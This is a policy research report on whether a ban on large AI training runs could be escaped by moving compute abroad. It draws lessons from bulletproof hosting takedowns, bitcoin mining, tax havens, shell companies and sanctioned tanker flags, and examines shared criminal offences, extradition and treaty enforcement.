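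Part of a business that the EU had sanctioned moved into the EU. On 18 May 2026 Dutch investigators arrested the two men behind WorkTitans on suspicion of breaking sanctions law and seized more than 800 servers, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports. One of the men denies intending to evade sanctions and says the transfer took place before the sanctions applied. The business had kept going for about a year after the sanctions. The newspaper de Volkskrant found that WorkTitans and its network supplier were the most-used networks in pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies in November 2025. The supplier says it saw no unusual traffic. The seizure destroyed customers' data, but no known figures show whether attacks fell afterwards.

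In March 2026 Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, began offering customers a plan to protect them from police action. After an official police request, it would move the customer to a shell company and switch the server back on, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). The offer did not mention moving the customer to another country.

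American authorities seized the main web domain of Virtualine, a bulletproof hosting provider, in October 2026. In the same operation, Dutch police seized dozens of its servers from a data centre in Limburg, taking hundreds of virtual servers offline and obtaining data on more than 3,000 customers (Cybernews, *Bulletproof hosting provider taken offline in crackdown*). Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments to such hosts that the research firm TRM Labs had traced that year. TRM describes it as disrupted but not completely shut down (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*).

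Virtualine claimed that it could rebrand in about a day, but its network had become very hard to reach. A week after the seizure, there was no proof that it had restored service to a known customer, according to Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] The Criminal Host Sold a Recovery Plan*. A week is too short to judge, given that spam took four months to recover. Fifty other such hosts had lost their network identifiers in the previous year, and government agencies warn that a host can obtain a new identifier within five business days.

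The Netherlands appears in all three of these cases. Dutch police had also seized about 250 servers from another criminal host, named in more than 80 investigations, according to teiss' *Dutch police seize hundreds of servers in takedown of criminal hosting network*. The country's large hosting industry and fast connections attract criminals just as they attract other customers. Dutch police also raid data centres, so the country is probably over-represented in the evidence. Servers in Russia may be just as important to criminals, but researchers rarely get to study them.

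### How far AI training resembles either

| | Bitcoin mining | Criminal hosting | Large AI training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost | A few thousand dollars a machine | About $35 a month for a virtual server, $146 for a physical one | About $3 billion for a 100-megawatt site, or $14 million in rent for 10^25 FLOP |
| Smallest useful unit | One machine | Part of one server | Thousands of chips in one place |
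| Visibility | Low if spread over small sites | Low, among lawful customers | High for the building, low for the tenant |
| Time to restart elsewhere | Weeks or months | Days | Short if a cluster is free to rent, two to three years if not |
| Suppliers | A few makers of machines | Hundreds of hosting companies | One dominant chip designer |

Mining can continue in secret because each machine works alone. A miner could spread nearly 14,000 machines over hundreds of warehouses and farms. Together they would use about 48 megawatts, as much as an H100 cluster that could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three months. A large training run cannot be split up and hidden like that, so a government that banned such runs should find it easier to remove them from its territory than China found it to remove miners.

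Moving abroad would also be harder for an AI developer than for a bitcoin miner. Miners can truck their machines to any place with a shed and a power line, and most of the growth outside China still took more than three months to appear. A developer would have to spend years building a cluster unless it could rent a finished one. Renting would put it closer to the position of MaxiDed's customers, who could choose from 394 hosting companies and just opened another account, though the developer would have only a few hosts to choose from.

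The Cambridge survey found that a few companies dominate the market for mining machines, but this did not slow the miners' move abroad. The leading makers are Chinese, and China let them keep selling abroad and let miners take their machines with them. Concentration among suppliers limits displacement only if a government uses it to control where the hardware goes.

The hosting cases apply best to small AI jobs, such as running a stolen model, where losing a few servers every month would be little more than a nuisance. A crackdown on hosts might disrupt such jobs for a few months, as happened with McColo. Frontier training occupies a whole data centre for months, so losing the site partway through would cost far more than six days' rent.

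Converting an old bitcoin mine could be faster than building a new AI site. Hashrate Index describes American miners converting their land and power connections to AI use as mining becomes less profitable. A converted mine still needs new cooling, better network links and AI chips. But a country that attracted miners with cheap power may already have some of the land and power connections a displaced AI developer would need.

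## Which countries become havens for hidden money, shell companies and evasive shipping?

People who hide money abroad have mostly chosen small, rich, well-governed places such as Switzerland, Luxembourg and Singapore. When governments made the havens share bank records, some depositors moved their money to places that had not agreed to share, the largest of which is now the United States. Most shipowners likewise choose well-run registries, even if the country behind the registry is poor. Owners of sanctioned oil tankers, however, have moved their ships from one weak registry to the next, and some of these ships now fly the flags of countries that never registered them.

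Banks report their foreign deposits every quarter, so economists can measure how money moves between tax havens far better than anyone can count smuggled chips or criminals' servers. But the comparison with data centres is weak, because an owner can send money to another country within days at little cost.

### Small, rich and well governed

According to Laffitte's *The Market for Tax Havens*, there are almost 50 tax havens today, most of them small countries at the edge of large markets. Any government can cut its taxes, and havens have grown much faster than the world economy, so it is odd that more countries have not tried to become havens.

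In *Which countries become tax havens?*, Dharmapala and Hines (2009) examined whether the quality of government could explain why some places become havens. They found governance scores for 33 of the 41 havens on an existing list and compared them with the scores of 176 other countries and territories. The score averages five measures: citizens' voice, political stability, effective government, the rule of law and control of corruption. It has a world average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Havens averaged 0.73 and the others −0.13.

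Rich countries tend to be better governed, so that gap might only reflect wealth. Dharmapala and Hines therefore used a probit model, which estimates how a country's characteristics change the probability that it is a haven. After they allowed for income, population, UN membership, region, access to the sea and distance from the main centres of capital, better-governed countries were still more likely to be havens. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, an improvement from Brazil's level of governance to Portugal's raised the probability from 26% to 61%. That estimate rests on only 56 small countries and is only borderline statistically significant, but the link across all 208 countries and territories in the main test is firmer.

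Good government may not be what makes a country a haven, since today's havens were already havens in the early 1980s and there is no earlier period to compare. But Dharmapala and Hines offer a plausible explanation for the link, which is that a low tax rate attracts investors only if they trust the government not to seize their assets or raise the tax later. The researchers tested this on American companies' investments in 55 countries. In the better-governed half, a tax rate one percentage point lower went with about 6% more American investment, while in the other half the tax rate made no measurable difference.

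The study covers business uses of havens, most of them lawful, and its list leaves out the United States and Britain. It also cites earlier research that found no link between how well a place was governed and whether the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had named it as a centre of money laundering. Criminals may therefore care less than companies about good government. An AI developer escaping a ban would fall somewhere between the two, because it would want both to protect its investment and to hide it.

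### Bank deposits after the 2009 treaties

In April 2009 the G20 countries threatened havens with sanctions if they kept refusing to share bank information. To satisfy them, a haven had to sign treaties with at least 12 countries. Within five days every haven had promised to do so, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties. Almost a third were with other havens, and those treaties did nothing for the countries losing tax revenue.

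The treaties were weak because a government could request information only about a particular taxpayer it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 such requests from 2006 to 2010, although one Swiss bank had admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, measured what depositors did next. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, gave them confidential figures on how much the residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, quarter by quarter, from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They could see, for example, how much French residents kept in Switzerland before and after the two countries amended their tax treaty in August 2009. Their basic equation was

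log(D) = α + β·Signed + pair effect + quarter effect + error

D is the amount that one country's residents hold on deposit in one haven in a given quarter. Signed is 1 if the two countries have a treaty and 0 otherwise. The pair effect removes anything constant about the two countries, such as distance or a common language, and the quarter effect removes shocks that hit all havens at once, such as the financial crisis. β is then the change in deposits after a treaty, compared with pairs that had not signed one.

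The estimate of β was −0.116, which corresponds to a fall in deposits of about 11%. Companies also keep deposits in havens, and the treaties gave them no reason to move that money. If tax evaders owned about half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, evaders withdrew about 22% of their money from a haven after a treaty.

Much of the money that left seems to have gone to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by an average of 1.2% in each haven with which it had no treaty, but not in havens with which it already had one. The increase was 1.8% in havens that had also stayed out of a European scheme for taxing savings. Deposits in Cyprus, which signed only two treaties that met the OECD's standard, grew by 60% between 2007 and 2011, while deposits in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell by 15%. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7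 trillion.

In secret recordings, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people discussed his client's two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million. He suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France. After newspapers reported on the tapes, the money went back to France.

Two checks support the view that the treaties caused the fall. Deposits between countries that later signed had not already been growing more slowly, and deposits between banks, which play no part in personal tax evasion, did not change after a treaty. The evidence on where the money went is less secure. When Johannesen and Zucman allowed for anything else that might have affected each country or haven in a given year, they still found a modest fall but could no longer detect the shift to other havens. Their data also leave out shares and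 bonds, which made up about three-quarters of foreigners' funds in Switzerland.

The treaties may have added little to depositors' risk of being caught, which would have given them little reason to move their money. Their response therefore doesn't establish that people with easily moved assets seldom move them. Developers facing a well-enforced training ban would have a much stronger reason to leave, though moving would also cost them far more.

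### When nearly all the havens joined

In 2014 governments agreed on a much stronger system, the Common Reporting Standard. Every year, banks report accounts that belong to foreign residents to the local tax authority, which passes the details to each owner's home country without waiting for a request. The United States did not join and uses its own system, FATCA, which requires foreign banks to report on American customers but gives other countries much less information in return.

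| | Treaties of 2009–2011 | Common Reporting Standard |
|---|---|---|
| How a tax authority gets information | By asking about a particular suspect | Automatically, every year |
| Coverage | About 1,000 links between countries by mid-2011, out of a possible 11,000 | 125 tax administrations in 2025 |
| Measured fall in haven deposits | About 11% after a treaty | 11.5% on average |
| Where deposits rose | Havens without a treaty | The United States |

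The 11.5% figure comes from *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020). It is not strictly comparable with the earlier 11%, because it compares havens with other countries, whereas Johannesen and Zucman compared pairs of jurisdictions with and without a treaty. Casi and colleagues estimate the short-term fall in the havens at about $45 billion and the rise in the United States at about $55 billion.

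To isolate the American gain, Casi and colleagues compared deposits in the United States with those in other non-haven countries, controlling for events in the depositors' home countries. In a working version of the study, American deposits were 10.9% higher by this comparison after the standard took effect. However, the data do not trace individual sums between accounts, and they end in September 2017. The American gain was also larger than the havens' loss, so some of it probably came from elsewhere.

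Later estimates support the same conclusion. Tax Justice Network's *State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025) ranks the United States as the most popular place to hide wealth by 2021, partly because it had not joined the standard. The network campaigns against tax havens, and its ranking is indirect because it infers hidden wealth from gaps in countries' investment statistics. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) estimates that Latin Americans keep 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. American banks do not have to identify the people behind accounts held by companies. If money in the United States is still secret in practice, the share of Latin Americans' offshore wealth open to automatic reporting falls from 76% to 44%.

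The standard still greatly reduced hidden offshore wealth, even though total offshore wealth has stayed at about 7% of the world's household financial wealth since 2001. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) reports that automatic exchange may have closed up to 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap. Before the reforms, owners failed to declare more than 90% of offshore wealth worldwide. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) concludes that tax evasion can no longer be the main reason for keeping money abroad.

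Hong Kong has grown as a wealth centre even though it adopted the standard. In 2025 it overtook Switzerland as the largest centre for cross-border wealth, with $2.9 trillion, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate reported in Bloomberg's *Hong Kong Overtakes Switzerland as Top Offshore Wealth Hub* (2026). The growth came from mainland Chinese money and a recovering stock market. A place that first attracted business partly through secrecy can therefore keep that business for other reasons. A country that attracted data centres with lax rules could likewise keep them after tightening those rules.

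Denmark is probably one of the better cases. The wealth that havens report under the standard is about 40% below independent estimates of what they hold. Enforcement also varies widely. According to research that Parrinello summarises, strong enforcement by a haven increased the money returning home by up to 73%, while weak enforcement had no effect, so a country can sign the agreement and remain a haven.

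Some people changed what they owned instead of where they kept it. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property, which the standard does not cover. Chinese technology companies similarly planned to spend more on Chinese chips after Washington restricted the rental of Nvidia chips abroad.

### Who sells anonymous companies

A shell company does no business of its own and often exists to hold assets for someone else. Firms in most countries will set one up for a fee. International standards require these firms to identify the real owner, and *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) tested whether they do.

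The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, randomly varying the message. In the baseline version, the customer came from a rich, low-risk country. Other versions suggested corruption or a link to terrorist financing, mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money for secrecy.

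Almost half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Firms in well-known tax havens and in developing countries followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling a firm about the rules made no difference. Offering to pay extra made firms less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms were less likely to reply to a customer who might be financing terrorism, but some still offered an anonymous company.

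The most likely explanation is that rich countries had spent years pressing the havens to check customers, sometimes by blacklisting havens, and had put much less pressure on their own firms. At the time, American law did not generally require these firms to identify a company's owner, so many that failed the test were acting lawfully. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners to the government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

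The experiment tracked only email replies, and some of the firms might have asked for documents later, before forming a company. It is still unusually good evidence, because the researchers assigned the messages at random and observed what firms did rather than asking them in a survey. It suggests that a country's wealth and reputation are poor guides to how carefully its businesses check their customers.

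### Flags for merchant ships and sanctioned tankers

A merchant ship takes its nationality from the country that registers it, and on the high seas only that country can normally police it. The law of the sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag but lets each country set its own conditions, so an owner in Athens can register a ship in Panama without sending it there. American owners began using Panama's flag in the 1920s, some so their passenger ships could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Low taxes and the freedom to hire cheaper foreign crews have attracted owners ever since. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage.

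Liberia seems to be an exception to the link between havens and good government. Dharmapala and Hines left it out of their main tests because civil war had damaged the state so badly that including it distorted the results. A private company in Virginia runs Liberia's ship registry, as another does for the Marshall Islands, and an American-run registry kept working throughout the civil wars. Shipowners need a flag that banks will accept when they lend against the ship and that port inspectors consider low risk. A competent registry can meet both needs even under a weak government.

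Owners of sanctioned tankers have had to accept less attractive ship registries. In December 2022 the EU banned most imports of Russian crude oil by sea, and the G7 countries barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude sold to other buyers above a fixed price. Russia turned to a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners. As Western governments sanctioned individual ships, the large registries began to remove them. Panama adopted a decree in October 2024 to remove ships on international sanctions lists from its registry.

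Gabon, which had registered few large ships before, took in many of these tankers, including some from Sovcomflot, the Russian state shipping company, that had previously flown Liberia's flag. In July 2025 Britain sanctioned the company in the United Arab Emirates that ran Gabon's registry. Owners also used the flags of the Comoros, Sierra Leone and the Gambia, though the Gambia struck off dozens of tankers that November. Some ships ended up with no valid registration. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group in Finland, counted more than 100 tankers in Russia's shadow fleet that had sailed under a false flag in the first nine months of 2025.

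A ship with a false flag has no nationality, which gives foreign navies more right to board it. By the end of 2025, owners were increasingly choosing Russia's flag, but it did not always protect their ships. In January 2026, American forces seized the *Marinera*, a tanker linked to Venezuela's oil trade that had switched to the Russian flag during the chase.

Pressure on registries thus pushed these tankers towards less reputable flags and finally towards the flag of a state with its own interest in the trade. But Russia continued to export large amounts of oil by sea, and the ships could keep sailing while their owners re-registered them.

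### How far AI computing would follow the same pattern

The evidence on American investment is the most useful for AI because it concerns long-term business assets abroad. Low taxes attracted more of that investment only to well-governed countries. Owners cannot withdraw a data centre like a bank deposit, so they have even more reason to choose a government they trust. Lenient AI laws would probably bring little investment to a country where owners feared losing their data centres. However, the study measured responses to tax rates, and a developer facing prison at home might accept a worse-governed country, as the tanker owners did.

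Liberia's registry suggests that a host country can have weak institutions if someone else supplies reliable ones. A cloud company from a well-governed country could run a data centre in a badly governed one and offer its tenants contracts that they can enforce elsewhere. But an American operator must also obey the American government, so a developer escaping American law would have to choose between an operator it can trust and one that the American government cannot reach.

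AI computing would gather in fewer places than hidden money, and few of those places would be traditional havens. The average haven that Dharmapala and Hines studied had 1.15 million people. If it used about one kilowatt per person, which is typical of rich countries, its total electricity use would be a little over one gigawatt. A one-gigawatt data centre would almost double that. Banks, by contrast, can take another billion dollars in deposits without building anything. A cluster that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months would need 48 megawatts, adding only about 4% to the haven's electricity use. Small states could therefore host runs near the thresholds in current laws, but they would struggle to host the largest ones.

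Much like money, a company's registration can be moved to a haven without moving its machines. Aolani and MaxiDed both used Caribbean registrations for businesses whose machines were elsewhere. Developers could use the traditional havens in the same way to escape a training ban that applied only to companies registered in the country that passed it.

Countries outside an AI agreement could attract displaced training only if they had spare clusters. Depositors reacted to a treaty within two or three quarters, and a bank in any haven could take their money. But most countries that refused to join an AI agreement could take very little work at first, because so little of the world's AI computing is outside the United States and China. Construction of new clusters is also visible from space, so other governments would have time to pressure the host before the machines were running.

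A large country that stayed out would be a much bigger problem than a small haven. Most of the world's AI computing is in the United States, so if other countries banned large training runs and it did not, developers would have an obvious place to go. Something similar happened with bank secrecy. Dozens of small havens gave way under pressure, but the United States, which had led the campaign against secret accounts, stayed outside the common standard and gained deposits.

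Shell companies could hide who is using a data centre even when everyone can see the building. A host renting out a large cluster will want to know that the customer can pay, but it may not care who is behind the company. Investigators are still trying to find out who used the chips that Megaspeed bought. The shell-company experiment suggests that a host in London or Virginia would not necessarily check its customers more carefully than one in the Cayman Islands.

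## How far would a shared criminal offence close the gaps?

A shared criminal offence would make it harder for developers to escape a training ban by moving to another participating country. Police there could search the data centre, and any participating country could arrest an executive who passed through. The offence would do little about countries that stayed out, or that passed the law and never enforced it.

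Harmonisation means that several states agree to define an offence in the same way and, sometimes, to set similar penalties. No treaty in force does this for AI training, so the evidence comes from treaties on cybercrime, bribery and weapons. These are a fair guide to how governments would behave, but a weaker guide to how AI developers would behave.

### One executive, three countries

Suppose country A bans large training runs, including those its citizens oversee abroad. An executive from A supervises a banned run in a data centre in country B, then flies to a conference in country C. To convict her, A needs evidence from B and needs C to arrest her and hand her over.

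Requests for extradition and for evidence usually depend on dual criminality, the condition that the conduct is a crime in both countries. Courts look at what the person did, so the two countries can call the offence by different names. Most extradition treaties also require the conduct to be punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. The rules for evidence requests are often looser. A state may send public records without dual criminality but require it before its police search a building.

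| Who has the offence | Evidence in B | Arrest and extradition from C | Invented chance that A convicts her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | B's police normally cannot search the data centre for A | C normally cannot extradite her | 2% |
| A and C | As above | C can arrest and extradite her | 7% |
| A, B and C | B can seize the logs, question the staff and stop the run | C can arrest and extradite her, and so can B | 38% |

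Each percentage is the product of the chances that A learns of the run, that it gets the executive into custody and that a court convicts her. I set these at 60%, 10% and 40% when only A has the offence, at 60%, 30% and 40% when C has it too, and at 80%, 60% and 80% when all three do. C's law makes custody more likely but does not improve the evidence. B's law raises all three chances, and only B can stop the run before the model is finished. If B passed the law but its police never acted, the overall chance would fall back to 7%.

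Even if A and C have the same offence, C may refuse to extradite because the run took place outside A. Many treaties allow this unless C would punish the same conduct committed outside its own territory, so A and C have to agree on whether the offence covers conduct abroad as well as on what it forbids. C may also be unable to extradite anyone for a run that ended before its own law took effect. In 1999, for example, the British House of Lords ruled that Spain could seek the extradition of Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, only for torture after 1988, when Britain had made torture abroad a crime.

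The United States has had suspects arrested in third countries before. In 2018 police in Germany, Poland and Spain arrested three Ukrainians whom it accused of belonging to Fin7, a group that had attacked more than 100 American companies. Ukraine's constitution forbids it to extradite its own citizens, so the three would have been much safer from American prosecution at home. *Countering the Cyber Enforcement Gap* (2020) notes that arresting even these three took numerous law enforcement agencies, each with the skills to do its part.

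Prosecutors can sometimes get around the lack of a shared offence by charging a different crime that both countries recognise. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, whom the United States accused of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Canada had no equivalent sanctions, but a Canadian judge ruled that deceiving a bank is fraud in both countries, which satisfied dual criminality. An AI executive who lied to a lender or a cloud company about a training run would be exposed to extradition in the same way, but an executive who told no lies would not.

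The case harmed Canada. China detained two Canadians for nearly three years, and Meng flew home in 2021 after a deal with American prosecutors, without being extradited. A country in C's position might therefore hesitate to arrest an executive from a powerful state, even if the law clearly allowed it.

### When a country will not hand over its own citizens

If the executive were a citizen of B and stayed there, a shared offence might not be enough to get her extradited to A. Many states, including France, Germany, Brazil, China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, generally do not extradite their nationals, although EU countries mostly surrender theirs to one another.

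Treaties that create a shared offence usually include a duty to prosecute or extradite. The state that holds the suspect must either extradite her or pass the case to its own prosecutors. The duty does not guarantee a trial, because the prosecutors may decide that the evidence is too weak, and they may need to get most of it from abroad.

It can also take many years. In 2005 Belgium asked Senegal to extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, on charges that included torture. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that Senegal had to prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him, and a special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016. An executive might well fear a conviction eleven years later, but the model would have been in use for a decade by then.

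EU countries have relaxed the dual criminality requirement more than most. Under the European arrest warrant, they surrender suspects for 32 categories of offence, including computer-related crime, without checking that the conduct is also a crime under their own law. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. This arrangement requires each country to trust the others' courts, and few states outside the EU trust each other's courts as much.

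These rules do not apply to companies, because a company cannot be extradited. To collect a fine from a firm in B, A must either get B's courts to recognise its judgment or find assets the firm holds elsewhere.

### What a common offence would have to define

The draft treaty with the lowest proposed ban threshold, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The draft calls for national penalties only for prohibited research, such as work on training methods designed to evade the threshold. Its article on training specifies no penalties, so one member could impose a small fine and another 20 years in prison.

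The draft covers cross-border work more thoroughly. It bars members from funding, hosting, supervising or teaching prohibited research, and the commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. This resembles the executive's case, although the clause again covers research rather than training.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes a broader approach and would have members prohibit the development, deployment, transfer and possession of dangerous AI systems, whether civilian or military. No draft treaty appears to set a prison term for a training run. The texts that include prison sentences are national, such as the US superintelligence bill and a British bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that Sobel's bill provides for large fines or imprisonment, but that private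 members' bills like his very rarely become law.

Older agreements are more explicit about what national law has to do.

| Agreement | What national law must forbid | Penalty | Citizens' conduct abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP; prohibited research | Enough to deter, for research; none stated for training | Unclear |
| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, 1997 | Bribing foreign officials | Prison terms long enough to allow extradition | Covered |
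| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, holding or using chemical weapons | Criminal, with no length set | Covered |
| Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | Making, acquiring or financing weapons of mass destruction, by anyone but a state | "Effective" laws, with no length set | Not required |

A common offence for AI needs one threshold and one way of counting towards it. Chips can calculate at different levels of numerical precision, so two countries could reach different totals for the same training run. The MIRI draft uses either the raw count of operations or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. It also sets a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models, because otherwise a developer could start from an old model and stay below the main threshold.

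Members also have to agree on what the offender must have known. If A punishes recklessness and C punishes only intent, C may refuse to extradite an executive who chose not to count the compute. The MIRI draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Governments might accept that presumption between themselves, but many criminal courts would not, because the prosecution has to prove intent. An offence would be easier to apply if it covered anyone who knew a run would cross the threshold, or ignored a serious risk that it would, whatever they hoped to build.

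Liability for hosts and suppliers is harder to settle. A data-centre owner can probably recognise a very large run, whereas a lender or chip supplier sees much less. The law could reasonably punish hosts who knew of a banned run or deliberately avoided finding out, but lenders and suppliers only if they knew. China has proposed a stricter standard for a different set of crimes in a possible addition to the UN Convention against Cybercrime. Providers of technical support, advertising and payment services could be liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). Applying this standard to AI would push hosts to check their customers, but some would probably turn away lawful ones to be safe.

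International cooperation on an offence depends partly on the maximum prison sentence each country allows for it. Most extradition treaties require a maximum of at least a year. Once the UN Convention against Cybercrime is in force, its members will be able to request electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum of four years or more. They could therefore use the convention for a training offence with a four-year maximum, without needing a separate treaty, although a member could still refuse a request if it had no such offence. The fines that the EU and California impose would not support extradition.

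Any offence will also have exemptions. The MIRI draft would let its technical body authorise some activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Governments would probably want to exempt their own laboratories, as Resolution 1540 in effect does by covering only non-state actors, but training runs in state laboratories are among those that other governments would fear most. Employees who report a banned run need protection, since they may have taken part in it. The MIRI draft would forbid members from prosecuting these employees and require members to offer them asylum.

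### Cybercrime: cooperation mattered more than membership

The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its parties to criminalise hacking and related acts and to help each other investigate. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation*, studied the convention's effect on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. They used records of real attacks on targets in 106 countries between 2004 and 2008. Enforcing the convention was associated with a fall of nearly 12% in attacks, according to a summary by Singapore Management University (SMU). There was no such effect in countries that enforced the convention but were unwilling to cooperate fully with others.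 A state can usually limit its commitment in this way by making a reservation, a statement on joining that it will not be bound by a particular clause.

That is the best available evidence that a shared offence deters people mainly because governments help each other enforce it. It is not conclusive, since countries that made reservations may have differed in other ways.

The convention also displaced attacks to countries that had not signed, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). But the attackers had forged their addresses, so the data show where the victims were but not where the attackers were. The attackers seem to have picked different targets, which doesn't mean they moved to another country. The finding supports the idea that offenders notice differences between laws, but it can't be used to estimate how many AI developers would relocate.

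### Bribery: outsiders took over some of the business

The 46 current members of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention must punish their own companies for bribing officials abroad. Foreign bribery resembles unauthorised AI training more than cybercrime does, because the offenders are companies with lawyers, competitors and offices in many countries.

Jensen and Malesky (2018), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, surveyed foreign companies in Vietnam. To get honest answers, they asked each company how many items on a list applied to it, but not which ones. Comparing answers to lists with and without bribery let them estimate how common it was across the group. After the OECD began reviewing enforcement in 2010, companies from member countries bribed less relative to companies from elsewhere. According to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD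 Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, bribery by companies from non-member countries rose enough to offset the fall.

The explanation Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) offered in *“Leakage” in international regulatory regimes* is that companies from member countries become weaker competitors for contracts and licences when they stop paying bribes. An outsider that pays a bribe is then more likely to win, so more outsiders find bribery worthwhile. Their evidence also came from Vietnam, where companies from both groups compete heavily, and they had no direct data on competition.

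*Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, a working paper by Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), is the first global test. It collects 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. The main analysis uses only the 658 cases that first emerged outside the company's own country, because an active prosecutor can make a country's companies look unusually corrupt.

Where companies from member countries faced little competition from outsiders, their bribery fell by an estimated amount about equal to its earlier average. Where competition was most intense, bribery by outsiders rose by nearly twice as much as bribery by members fell. Both figures are rough because most bribes never come to light, and the second applies only to the most intense competition. But together with the results from Vietnam, they suggest that a treaty can reduce bribery by companies from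 member countries without reducing the total.

In these studies, companies outside the treaty bribed more when companies inside it gave up bribery, so nobody had to move. AI developers also compete worldwide, so a ban in some countries would raise the rewards for training elsewhere. Developers there would probably respond more slowly than the bribing companies did, because large computing clusters are scarce.

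A shared offence can also deter lawful business. *The OECD Anti Bribery Convention Changing the Currents of Trade* (2024) estimates that members' exports to countries about as corrupt as Croatia fell by 5.6% relative to their exports to countries like Italy. Hosting companies from countries with a training ban might likewise leave permissive countries rather than risk prosecution, and operators from countries without a ban could take over their sites.

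### Passing a law and enforcing it

Most members of the OECD convention had anti-bribery laws for about a decade before the measured change in bribery. The first phase of OECD reviews checks that a country has a law, the second checks how the country applies it, and the third, which began in 2010, checks how far the country enforces it. Members brought 259 cases in 2005–2009 and 641 in 2010–2014. Crippa and colleagues found the change in bribery after the third phase began, and no similar change after the second.

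Governments have a reason to neglect such laws after passing them, because enforcement puts their own companies at a disadvantage. The convention requires prosecutors to ignore national economic interests and relations with other states. Even so, in 2006 British prosecutors dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the Saudi government threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. A government that depends on revenue from data centres, or on the goodwill of a state whose companies rent them, would face similar pressure.

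The host country was also seldom the first to act. Of the 1,445 bribery cases, 787 first emerged in the company's home country and only 307 in the country where it allegedly paid the bribe. The United States started another 231 cases as a third country, almost twice as many as all other third countries combined. If AI cases followed the same pattern, enforcement would depend mostly on A and on one or two powerful countries in C's position.

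Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been slow even to pass the laws it requires. Each member, of now 193, must make the activities it bans a crime and apply that law to its citizens abroad. In 2003, six years after the convention took effect, only about a third had laws that covered the main points. An action plan and years of legal help raised the share to roughly three-fifths by 2020. Many of the others had no chemical industry and little reason to hurry. A country with many AI chips would have less justification for delay.

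Resolution 1540 needed no ratification, because the Security Council used its binding powers in 2004 to order every UN member to adopt laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors. By 2022 nearly all members had reported at least once on what they had done, but the committee monitoring the resolution still found large gaps, particularly for biological materials. The Council could in principle do the same for AI training, and no country could then avoid the duty by declining to sign. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto such a resolution. Studies of both weapons regimes mostly count laws, and there seems to be no estimate of how much either regime changed people's behaviour.

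The UN Convention against Cybercrime is at a much earlier stage. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. After the signing, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, predicted that reaching forty ratifications would not take long.

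Nearly a year later, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam were the only states to have ratified the convention, according to *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* ("United Nations Convention against Cybercrime") in the Dutch government's treaty database. The database's English page, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, records a burst of new signatures in September 2026, which brought the total to 95, including the EU. Malaysia had signed, but Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United States had not. The Record reported that the United States was still reviewing the text at the time of the ceremony.

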